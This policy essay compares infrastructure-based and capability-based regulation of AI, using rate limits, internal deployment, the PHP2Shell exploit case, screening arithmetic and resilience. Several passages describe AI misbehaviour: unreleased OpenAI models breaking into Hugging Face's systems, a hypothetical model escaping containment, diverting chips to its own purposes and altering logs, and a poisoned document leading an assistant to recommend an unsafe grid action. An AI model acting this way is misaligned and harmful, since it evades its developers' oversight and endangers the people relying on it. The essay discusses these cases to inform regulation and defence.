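Limits on how fast customers can use a model show why the user's resources matter. Anthropic's lowest published tier allows 30,000 input tokens a minute, and its highest allows up to 10 million. The ten-round method uses about 3.2 million input tokens per question, so it would take almost two hours at the lowest tier and about 20 seconds at the highest. Such limits slow a casual attacker but barely affect one who can pose as a large business.

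If someone has removed a model's safeguards, a separate filter on the cloud company's servers could still block the model's answers. Google's cloud already adds its own controls, such as keeping prompts and responses for 60 days for certain powerful models, including Claude Mythos, regardless of the developer's policy.

A law would have to describe such controls carefully, because "output filtering" means a paid, adjustable product at Amazon, a free checking service at OpenAI and enforcement on the company's own servers at Anthropic. A rule that only required a filter would allow very different levels of protection. It would be better to specify which misuse the filter must stop and how often, and then test whether it does.

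Privacy is probably the hardest objection to monitoring inference, because the records can reveal what millions of people asked, whereas training records concern one developer's project. Ansari compares this kind of monitoring to communications surveillance rather than financial reporting, and thinks it is unsettled how much of it existing privacy laws permit. But countries without large training clusters can still regulate the services used within their borders, so inference may be the only stage they can influence much.

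### The case for regulating the developer as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base regulation on the developer itself. Their sample law covers any company or person that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and a law could count spending on computing instead.

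Some proponents of regulating AI companies compare them to banks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a safe financial product can become dangerous overnight if the bank fails to manage its risks, so regulators supervise the bank itself. AI systems also change constantly, and their safety depends on how the company monitors and protects them.

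A spending trigger avoids several disputes about counting compute, such as whether to include failed training runs. It also removes the need to define when an updated model counts as new. The law could instead require a developer to report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in its systems. The developer would also have to disclose any step it planned to take between reports that was likely to increase capability substantially.

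Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that a law triggered by dangerous capabilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. This is a serious objection, but an entity-based law avoids the problem only if it requires companies to test for those capabilities. If it only required companies to report what they found, it would also reward those that look less.

The duties could cover the whole organisation, including dangers that no test of a model would reveal. A foreign government might steal the details of a new algorithm, or a malicious employee might sabotage safety systems. Two models could also be more dangerous together than apart. In one example, a developer has a very capable agent without dangerous biological data and a weaker model that has learned some. Testing each model separately could miss what the two could do together.

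How strict the duties should be is a separate choice. Ball and Ramakrishnan list options ranging from public disclosure to the constant government oversight that nuclear plants receive, but don't endorse any of them. The options in between include having a chief risk officer report to the board and using independent auditors.

Some American measures already move in this direction. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), duties under the original FRONTIER Act would depend partly on the developer's size. California's SB 53 combines a compute threshold with a revenue test, but its duties extend to the company's internal governance and the security of unreleased weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider such a mixture a possible step towards a fully entity-based law.

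### Models used only inside companies

Entity-based rules have a clear advantage for models that a company uses but doesn't release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that such models often have fewer safeguards and more access than public ones. Researchers use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request. Some internal systems can change experimental code or start training runs, and no customers or outside researchers can notice when something goes wrong. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were also unreleased.

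Laws that apply at release can miss models used only inside the company that developed them. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so developers must publish a transparency report only when they do that. Both laws have separate provisions on internal use. For example, large developers must describe how they review risks before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company, though neither law defines how much use is extensive.

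California also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's database of AI laws, sets the interval at three months or "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses. The duty covers only frontier models, so it excludes capable internal models below the compute threshold.

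Kwon and Casper think the EU's AI Act probably covers most internal use, because it applies when a company puts a system into service for itself. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the question as open. Even if the Act does cover internal use, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a general description of the company's safety procedures, because the code of practice ties detailed model reports to placing a model on the market.

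An internal model can also change between reports. A company might assess a model in January and then give it new tools and training throughout February. If the company considers each change minor, it may not report anything until the next summary, by which time the model could be far more capable. Regulators also need to know that a model exists before they can ask about it. New York's law requires large developers to register, which identifies the companies but not their internal models.

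Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose asking companies what share of their internal inference goes to such models, how long the models work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Developers would also report benchmark scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. A regulator could compare these answers over time, which is hard to do with general assurances.

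Disclosure could reveal a company's research plans to competitors and show attackers how its safeguards work. News that the company had moved much of its computing to internal AI research might also push competitors to do the same. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish only summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. There is some evidence that outside access helps. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses that the company might never have discovered through a questionnaire.

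### Restructured companies, small developers and open weights

A company could try to avoid a $1 billion trigger by splitting $1.5 billion of research spending equally between two subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already deal with similar tricks. Banking law, for instance, tests whether companies are under common control. SB 53 adds the revenue of a developer's affiliates to its own but has no similar rule for training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier, and their defence is convincing on this point.

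A small company that really is independent is much harder to cover. At the price assumed earlier, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $14 million, so a developer could pay for 70 of them and stay below a $1 billion trigger. Lowering the trigger to $100 million would still allow seven runs and would bring in companies whose models pose little danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer if dangerous capabilities spread well behind the frontier. California's legislators likewise wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day need further legislation.

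A rule could have several triggers, any one of which would be enough for it to apply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests this for audits, with one threshold for general capability and others for specific risks. This would exempt a small company with an ordinary chatbot but cover one with a strong biology model. It would again require capability tests, but only in the fields where a small developer could do the most harm.

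Open-weight releases limit how well all of these rules work. An entity-based law can make a large developer test a model and its likely scaffolds before publishing the weights. Once the weights are public, someone who fine-tunes a copy at home is neither a large developer nor a cloud customer, and no service filters the model's answers. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that governments could restrict who may possess or use powerful models, but they worry about personal liberty and doubt that such restrictions would work without close international cooperation.

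They put more weight on making society harder to attack, partly by using frontier models for defence. Goemans and colleagues give an example from biology. The US government's AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA and similar material from suppliers with strong screening. If suppliers screened all their customers, they could stop a dangerous order regardless of which model had helped plan it or how much that model had improved since its last test.

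## The two approaches compared on the same risks, separately and combined

Suppliers that screen orders for synthetic DNA limit what people can do with a capable model without restricting the model itself. This kind of defence works much better against some risks than others. Four risks show how much the choice of approach matters: a cyberattack that uses an open-weight model, the failure of a provider that many banks use, loss of control over a model inside its developer, and environmental strain from data centres.

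### A cyberattack with an open-weight model

Suppose a criminal group downloads an open-weight model that is good at finding software flaws and runs it on a few rented chips. A regulator who tested the model before its release might have discovered this skill and stopped the release, but can't recall the group's copy. A regulator who monitors cloud services probably wouldn't notice such a small customer, but could identify software that most organisations use and help its maintainers repair it before the group breaks in.

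The nearest real case involves PHP, a free programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a server without logging in. Researchers had worked out how to exploit the flaws during audits that used AI. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, names the models as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Neither is open-weight, so the case is evidence only of what attackers could do with an equally capable open-weight model.

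The more serious flaw arises when PHP runs out of memory at the wrong moment. It stops abruptly, leaves some data half-built and then treats that data as valid. Most of the dates below come from *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) by the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language. The date of the first attacks comes from Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026).

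| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | While fixing problems from an outside audit, a PHP developer notices the first signs of the memory flaw, but nobody knows how to exploit it |
| 30 July 2026 | The security firm Calif begins an audit of PHP |
| 11 August | Calif reports a way to run code on PHP servers, and OpenAI separately reports the same cause |
| 17 October | Attackers make the first known attempts to use the flaws |
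| 20 October | The flaws' identification numbers leak online |
| 21 October | PHP releases the repairs |

The flaws were more than a decade old. The security team couldn't agree on a repair in 2024, because every option risked breaking existing software, allowing another kind of attack or forcing many outside developers to change their add-ons. Work on the problem kept stalling because there was no known way to exploit it. Calif found one within 12 days of starting its audit. AI capability created the danger in the sense that it helped turn a seemingly theoretical weakness into a way to take over servers. Human skill was still important. Calif used only generally available models, and said that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model.

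An emergency repair of the shared software then contained most of the danger. The maintainers had ten weeks between Calif's report and the public release. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that they used this time to get repairs to the biggest web hosts first. After the leak, the EU's and Britain's cybersecurity agencies advised organisations to take systems offline, and many websites were down until the repair was ready. On 27 October, Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, reported that the feared mass exploitation had apparently not happened.

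Some attacks did succeed. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes a suspected China-linked group that used an AI-assisted exploit to take full control of 25 servers. Corvin's *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (2026) covers what appears to be the same campaign, but gives the figure as 24 firewalls and lists targets in four countries. According to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026), attackers also reached password data at a European government body, and there were signs that they had used AI agents.

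The repair was also incomplete. Cran (2026, *PHP2Shell CVE-2026-109618 CVE-2026-109619*) found that 73.5% of internet-facing PHP services that disclose their version ran 8.1 or older. PHP no longer releases fixed versions of these, although it published corrected source code for some. Services that hide their version may be better maintained, so the true share could be lower. By 19 November, PHP had patched seven more critical flaws, including one left by an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Four days later, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described another way to break in.

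The limited damage has led some people to ask whether the alarm was justified. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, raises the possibility that the security industry overreacted. Two security companies, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, reported successful attacks and then retracted the reports. On 26 October, the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed both flaws as exploited, but Greig (2026), in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*, points out that its definition includes failed attempts. Still, the quiet week came after the biggest hosts had installed the repair, so it is weak evidence that the repair was unnecessary. Whittaker thinks luck also helped, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

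PHP isn't an input specific to AI, so rules on chips or cloud suppliers wouldn't have covered it. But the methods used to map AI's dependencies would have identified it as a chokepoint years earlier. Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency had paid for the 2024 audit that led to the first sign of trouble. The maintainers then lacked the staff and the decision-making process to finish the work, which they call a structural failure. They changed their priorities in August because of evidence of capability, a working exploit.

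### The failure of a provider that many banks use

Suppose 40 banks process payments through one company's AI model, and the service goes down for 15 hours, as part of Amazon's cloud did in October 2025. A regulator with a register of suppliers could have seen the shared dependency months in advance, required the company to practise recovering from an outage and asked each bank for a fallback. Capability tests would have given no warning, because the model would score the same before and after the failure.

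A capability-based rule could even cause this kind of failure. If tests showed that the same model could help someone make a pathogen, the European Commission could order the developer to withdraw it, and all 40 banks would lose the service at once. The financial overseer would want the model to keep running while the AI regulator wanted it switched off, and each might be unaware of the other's concern. They could avoid much of the damage by agreeing beforehand on a substitute, such as an older model without the dangerous capability, and testing whether the banks' software works with it.

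A provider can also fail without going offline. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Australian research agency CSIRO, describes an electricity company whose staff use a vendor's AI assistant to diagnose faults. An attacker alters a document that the assistant consults. The assistant then recommends an unsafe switching action that looks consistent with normal procedure, and an operator under time pressure accepts it. Other tools reuse the false information, which spreads the problem and delays recovery.

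In this scenario, the vendor could pass a reliability inspection and the model could pass every test of dangerous capabilities, because the danger comes from how the company connected the two to its own documents and procedures. Checking where the documents came from would help, as would limiting which actions staff can take on the assistant's advice alone. The scenario is hypothetical, but it's a good reason not to assume that supplier oversight and model tests together cover every risk.

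### Loss of control over a model inside its developer

The first useful evidence here comes from tests of a model's capabilities and tendencies. Before staff start using a new model, the developer can check whether it can break out of a restricted environment and how often it tries. A regulator can learn the results only if the law covers internal use, which American state laws do only weakly, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

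Infrastructure monitoring would probably come too late or be too coarse. If a model diverted 100 of a developer's 100,000 chips to its own purposes, the site's power use might change by 0.1% at most, which nobody outside would notice. The developer's logs could reveal the diversion if the model couldn't alter them. An outside company might notice only after the model had reached the company's systems.

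Infrastructure is more useful for limiting the damage. Thapa and colleagues propose "bounded deployment" for power grids and hospitals, which means giving an AI system only narrow permissions, isolating it from other systems, and requiring human approval for some actions. A developer could apply the same limits to its own research models. If copies of a model did reach outside machines, only the cloud companies renting out those machines could shut the copies down quickly. They would need a way to recognise the copies and a contact at the developer who would admit that there was a problem.

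Every safeguard in this case depends heavily on the developer. A regulator with its own evaluators inside the company, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, would depend less on the developer.

### Environmental strain from data centres

Data centres use electricity and, in many designs, water for cooling. The strain on local supplies depends on how much they use, where and when, and hardly at all on what their models can do. A data centre generating advertising pictures could overload a local power line as easily as one training a frontier model.

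Even training compute is a poor guide. At the efficiency assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 25,000 H100s about 116 days. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the run uses

25,000 × 1.4 kW × 116 days × 24 hours ≈ 97 million kilowatt-hours

A 1-gigawatt data centre running at full power uses that much in about four days. It could do so by serving thousands of small models, all far below any legal threshold. Inference could make the mismatch worse, because none of its computing counts as training. By the earlier estimates, the ten-round method that improved Qwen3-4B's mathematics takes about 800 times as much computing per question as a single answer.

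Location matters just as much. One gigawatt of new demand adds 10% to the peak in a region that needs 10 gigawatts, but only 1% in a region that needs 100. Water use matters more in dry areas, and emissions depend on the type of power plant used.

Infrastructure-based regulation is the better tool for limiting the strain that AI puts on the power grid. A large data centre needs land, permits and a grid connection, so officials can act years before it opens. They can require the operator to pay for new power lines, bring its own supply or cut its consumption when demand peaks. Cutting consumption is easier for training, which can often pause for a few hours, than for chatbots, whose users expect immediate answers. Outsiders can check much of this from meters and satellite images.

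Capability-based rules have one modest environmental use. Testers could report how much computing and electricity a system needed to reach a score, so that customers could choose one that used less of both and was still good enough. Policy on frontier models usually doesn't address the environment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, explicitly excludes the environmental effects of large data centres.

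### The approaches on common criteria

Compute thresholds appear in the infrastructure column of the table because they count an input, although lawmakers use them to guess at capability.

| Criterion | Infrastructure-based | Capability-based |
|---|---|---|
| How early it acts | Often years ahead, but with little detail about the harm | During or after training, with more detail |
| What an outsider can check | Buildings, power use, trade and some contracts | Open-weight models; private models only with access |
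| Missed dangers | Efficient models, free downloads, harm without an outage | Skills that testers didn't look for or failed to draw out; ordinary outages |
| False alarms | Large but harmless projects | Skills that people use mainly for defence |
| Ease of evasion | Hard for the largest sites, easier for small or divided projects | Easy if the developer controls the tests |
| Speed of ageing | Slow for factories, fast for compute thresholds | Very fast for tests, slower for descriptions of dangerous skills |
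| Reach across borders | Strong at chokepoints | Mostly companies that operate or sell in the country |
| Cost | Low for records, high for repairs and spare capacity | High for each model tested in depth |
| Competition | Can entrench approved suppliers | Favours developers that can afford testing |
| State power | Can cut off customers or whole countries | Can block releases and expose secret weaknesses |

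The infrastructure-based approach gave earlier warning partly because its warning was less detailed. Anyone could have known for years that a serious flaw in PHP would affect most of the web, but nobody could have predicted from PHP's popularity that a working exploit would exist in August 2026. Tests of what AI could do with the code gave maintainers much less notice but showed them what to fix.

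Outsiders can count the cooling units on a data center's roof without permission, whereas METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to study how fast its models were improving. But anyone can test an open-weight model, and it is impossible to find every place where one runs. Capability tests are therefore more open to public checking for open-weight models, which are also the models regulators can do least about after release.

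Capability-based work also produces many false alarms. Between July and October 2026, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The team says AI-assisted research has greatly increased the number of reports it gets. Capability-based work can miss dangers too. The foundation had scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but in its account it doesn't credit that scan with finding the exploit.

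A developer can hide what a model can do more easily than it can hide a gigawatt of power use, because it only has to test the model carelessly. Customers with smaller projects can still hide their computing use by splitting the work among several cloud providers.

A list of the main chip factories stays accurate much longer than a compute threshold or a set of test questions stays useful. A capability description such as "can help a novice make a pathogen" also lasts if someone keeps writing new tests for it.

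Export controls give a few governments influence over buyers everywhere, though smuggling weakens it. Capability rules need either a market that foreign developers want to enter or an international agreement. Repairs to shared software can reach every country without a treaty, but most users can't be forced to install them. Anyone could install PHP's new version for free, but CISA could order only American civilian agencies to do so, and gave them until 29 October.

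Developers and regulators pay to test models, but shared software often has no obvious payer. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors protecting code that much of the web relies on. Whittaker criticises large technology companies for not paying their share. Requiring them to pay it would probably cost them little, although it might also give them more influence over PHP.

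Both approaches give governments power that they could misuse. A state that controls chips can cut off the supply to a rival's hospitals as well as its military laboratories. If a state requires developers to hand over the results of cyber tests, it may learn of unrepaired software flaws and keep them secret to use for spying. A duty to report those flaws promptly to the software's maintainers would reduce that second danger.

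### A two-stage screen with invented numbers

The usual way to combine the approaches is to select models by training compute and then test the selected ones. Suppose there are 400 new models, of which 8 are dangerous, and the regulator has 1,200 person-weeks for testing. With a high compute threshold, the regulator tests 40 models and can spend 30 person-weeks on each. With a lower threshold, it tests 120 models and can spend 10 person-weeks on each.

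| | High threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Models selected | 40 | 120 |
| Dangerous models among them | 7 | 8 |
| Share of those that the tests catch | 80% | 60% |
| Dangerous models caught, on average | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Dangerous models missed, on average | 2.4 | 3.2 |

The lower threshold selects every dangerous model for testing, but testers catch fewer of them than under the high threshold because they spend less time on each model. The lower threshold also causes more false alarms. If the tests wrongly flag 5% of harmless models, the high threshold produces about 1.7 (5% of 33) and the lower one 5.6 (5% of 112). More than half the models flagged under the lower threshold would then be harmless.

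Let k be the number of dangerous models above the high threshold, and let H and L be the shares that the tests catch under the high and lower thresholds. The lower threshold catches more when

8 × L > k × H

With k = 7 and H = 80%, L has to exceed 70% for the low threshold to catch more dangerous models. A larger budget or better automated tests could raise L that far. The result also reverses if enough of the dangerous models fall below the high threshold. With k = 6 the two designs tie at 4.8, and with k = 5 the high threshold catches only 4. If developers keep finding more efficient training methods, k will fall over time, and the high threshold could stop being the better choice within a year.

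Counting models also treats them as equally dangerous. Suppose the one that the high threshold misses could do w times as much harm as each of the others. The lower threshold would then prevent 0.6 × (7 + w) units of harm, compared with 5.6 for the high one, so it would do better if w were greater than about 2.3.

A third design does better than either. The regulator keeps the high threshold but can add individual models based on other evidence, as the European Commission can under the AI Act. If someone reports the eighth dangerous model, the regulator tests 41 models almost as thoroughly as before and catches nearly 6.4 dangerous ones on average. This depends on someone noticing the model, so it needs a public reporting channel and people who will act on reports.

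### Compute as a filter for capability tests

Heim and Koessler, and Pistillo and colleagues, want to use compute in this way and then use test results to decide what safeguards a model needs. The example supports this approach when testers are scarce and compute still separates dangerous models from harmless ones reasonably well. Evidence from 2026 has cast doubt on the second condition.

The most damaging objection to a filter is that its mistakes stay hidden. The calculation above required knowing how many models were dangerous. A real regulator that never tests models below the threshold would not know whether it had missed one dangerous model or 30.

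Random tests below the threshold would partly address this. Under the high threshold, 360 models go untested. If the regulator picked 20 of them at random, it would have less than a 6% chance of picking the single dangerous one. But if 36 of the 360 were dangerous, a sample of 20 would include at least one almost 90% of the time. Sampling would therefore be fairly good at showing that the threshold has stopped working, though it would probably miss a rare dangerous model. At 30 person-weeks each, the 20 extra tests would take half the regulator's budget, so it would probably have to use shorter tests.

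### Choosing thresholds by their purpose

The California report advises lawmakers more broadly to state what they want to achieve, design the threshold to match, and provide ways to change it later. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and mention the number of users as an alternative to compute. They also want policymakers to be able to replace the measure as well as adjust the threshold's value.

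This advice would produce a different trigger for each of the four risks. For cyberattacks, the trigger could be a model's skill at exploiting flaws, and for provider failures, the number of banks that rely on a service. Rules on loss of control could apply once a capable model can act with little supervision within the company that developed it. Environmental rules could start at a certain number of megawatts. A single compute threshold would not suit any of these purposes well.

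However, lawmakers can accept the advice and still write a rigid law. California enacted SB 53 a few months after the report, and only the legislature can change that law's compute threshold. The report wasn't meant to endorse or oppose particular bills, which partly excuses this. But its advice to include a way of updating thresholds doesn't settle the hardest question, which is whom to trust with that power. An agency can act quickly but may give in to lobbying, while a legislature is more accountable but may take years.

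Separate triggers would also have a drawback, because one large developer could end up reporting to a cyber agency, a financial overseer, an AI regulator and a grid operator. These bodies could share one set of basic facts about the company's models, sites and customers, which would save the developer some work and might help them notice when their orders conflict.

### Investing in societal resilience

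Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on preparing society. They take a position between people who expect superintelligence to remake society and people who defend the status quo. They argue that AI is transformative and its capabilities will keep improving quickly, but that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

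Resilience is the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, whatever the cause. For the four risks, it would include paid maintainers for shared software, tested substitutes for important providers, systems that an escaped model can't easily enter, and spare capacity on the grid. Its practical advantage over both regulatory approaches is that nobody has to predict which model will be dangerous or who will misuse it. For example, fixing a server's vulnerabilities helps protect it whether an attacker uses an open-weight model or no AI.

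Thapa and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion about essential services, that the most effective defences are "rarely model-only mitigations". Their framework covers new AI capabilities, compromised supply chains, the spread of failures, human control and the capacity to respond. They base their conclusion on a structured review of other research rather than on measured outcomes, so it is informed judgement more than proof. The PHP case is better evidence, but it is only one case, and AI tools and their makers contributed a lot to the repair.

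The main difficulty is that resilience needs time. PHP's defenders had ten weeks because the researchers who first found a working exploit chose to report it. Criminals with an equally good open-weight model would have given them no time. Some harms are also irreversible. A hospital can restore its computers from backups, but an engineered disease would kill people while factories were still producing a vaccine.

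The argument about pace is weakest for cyberattacks. Kapoor and colleagues themselves see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. An exploit either works or it doesn't, so AI can improve especially fast at cyberattacks. The organisations that have to install patches change much more slowly, as the number of servers still running old versions of PHP shows.

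Control over a model's release could give defenders some of the time they lack. OpenAI uses the term "Defender's Window" for the period in which defenders can use frontier AI to find flaws before criminals do. A regulator could deliberately create such a window. If tests showed that a new open-weight model was much better at exploiting software than earlier ones, the regulator could make the developer wait, say, 90 days before publishing the weights. During that period, maintainers of the most widely shared software would get supervised access to the model and money for repairs. The regulator would use capability tests to decide whether the delay was necessary and a map of dependencies to decide who got access first. The delay would bind only developers that the government could reach, and it wouldn't protect servers whose owners never installed the repairs.
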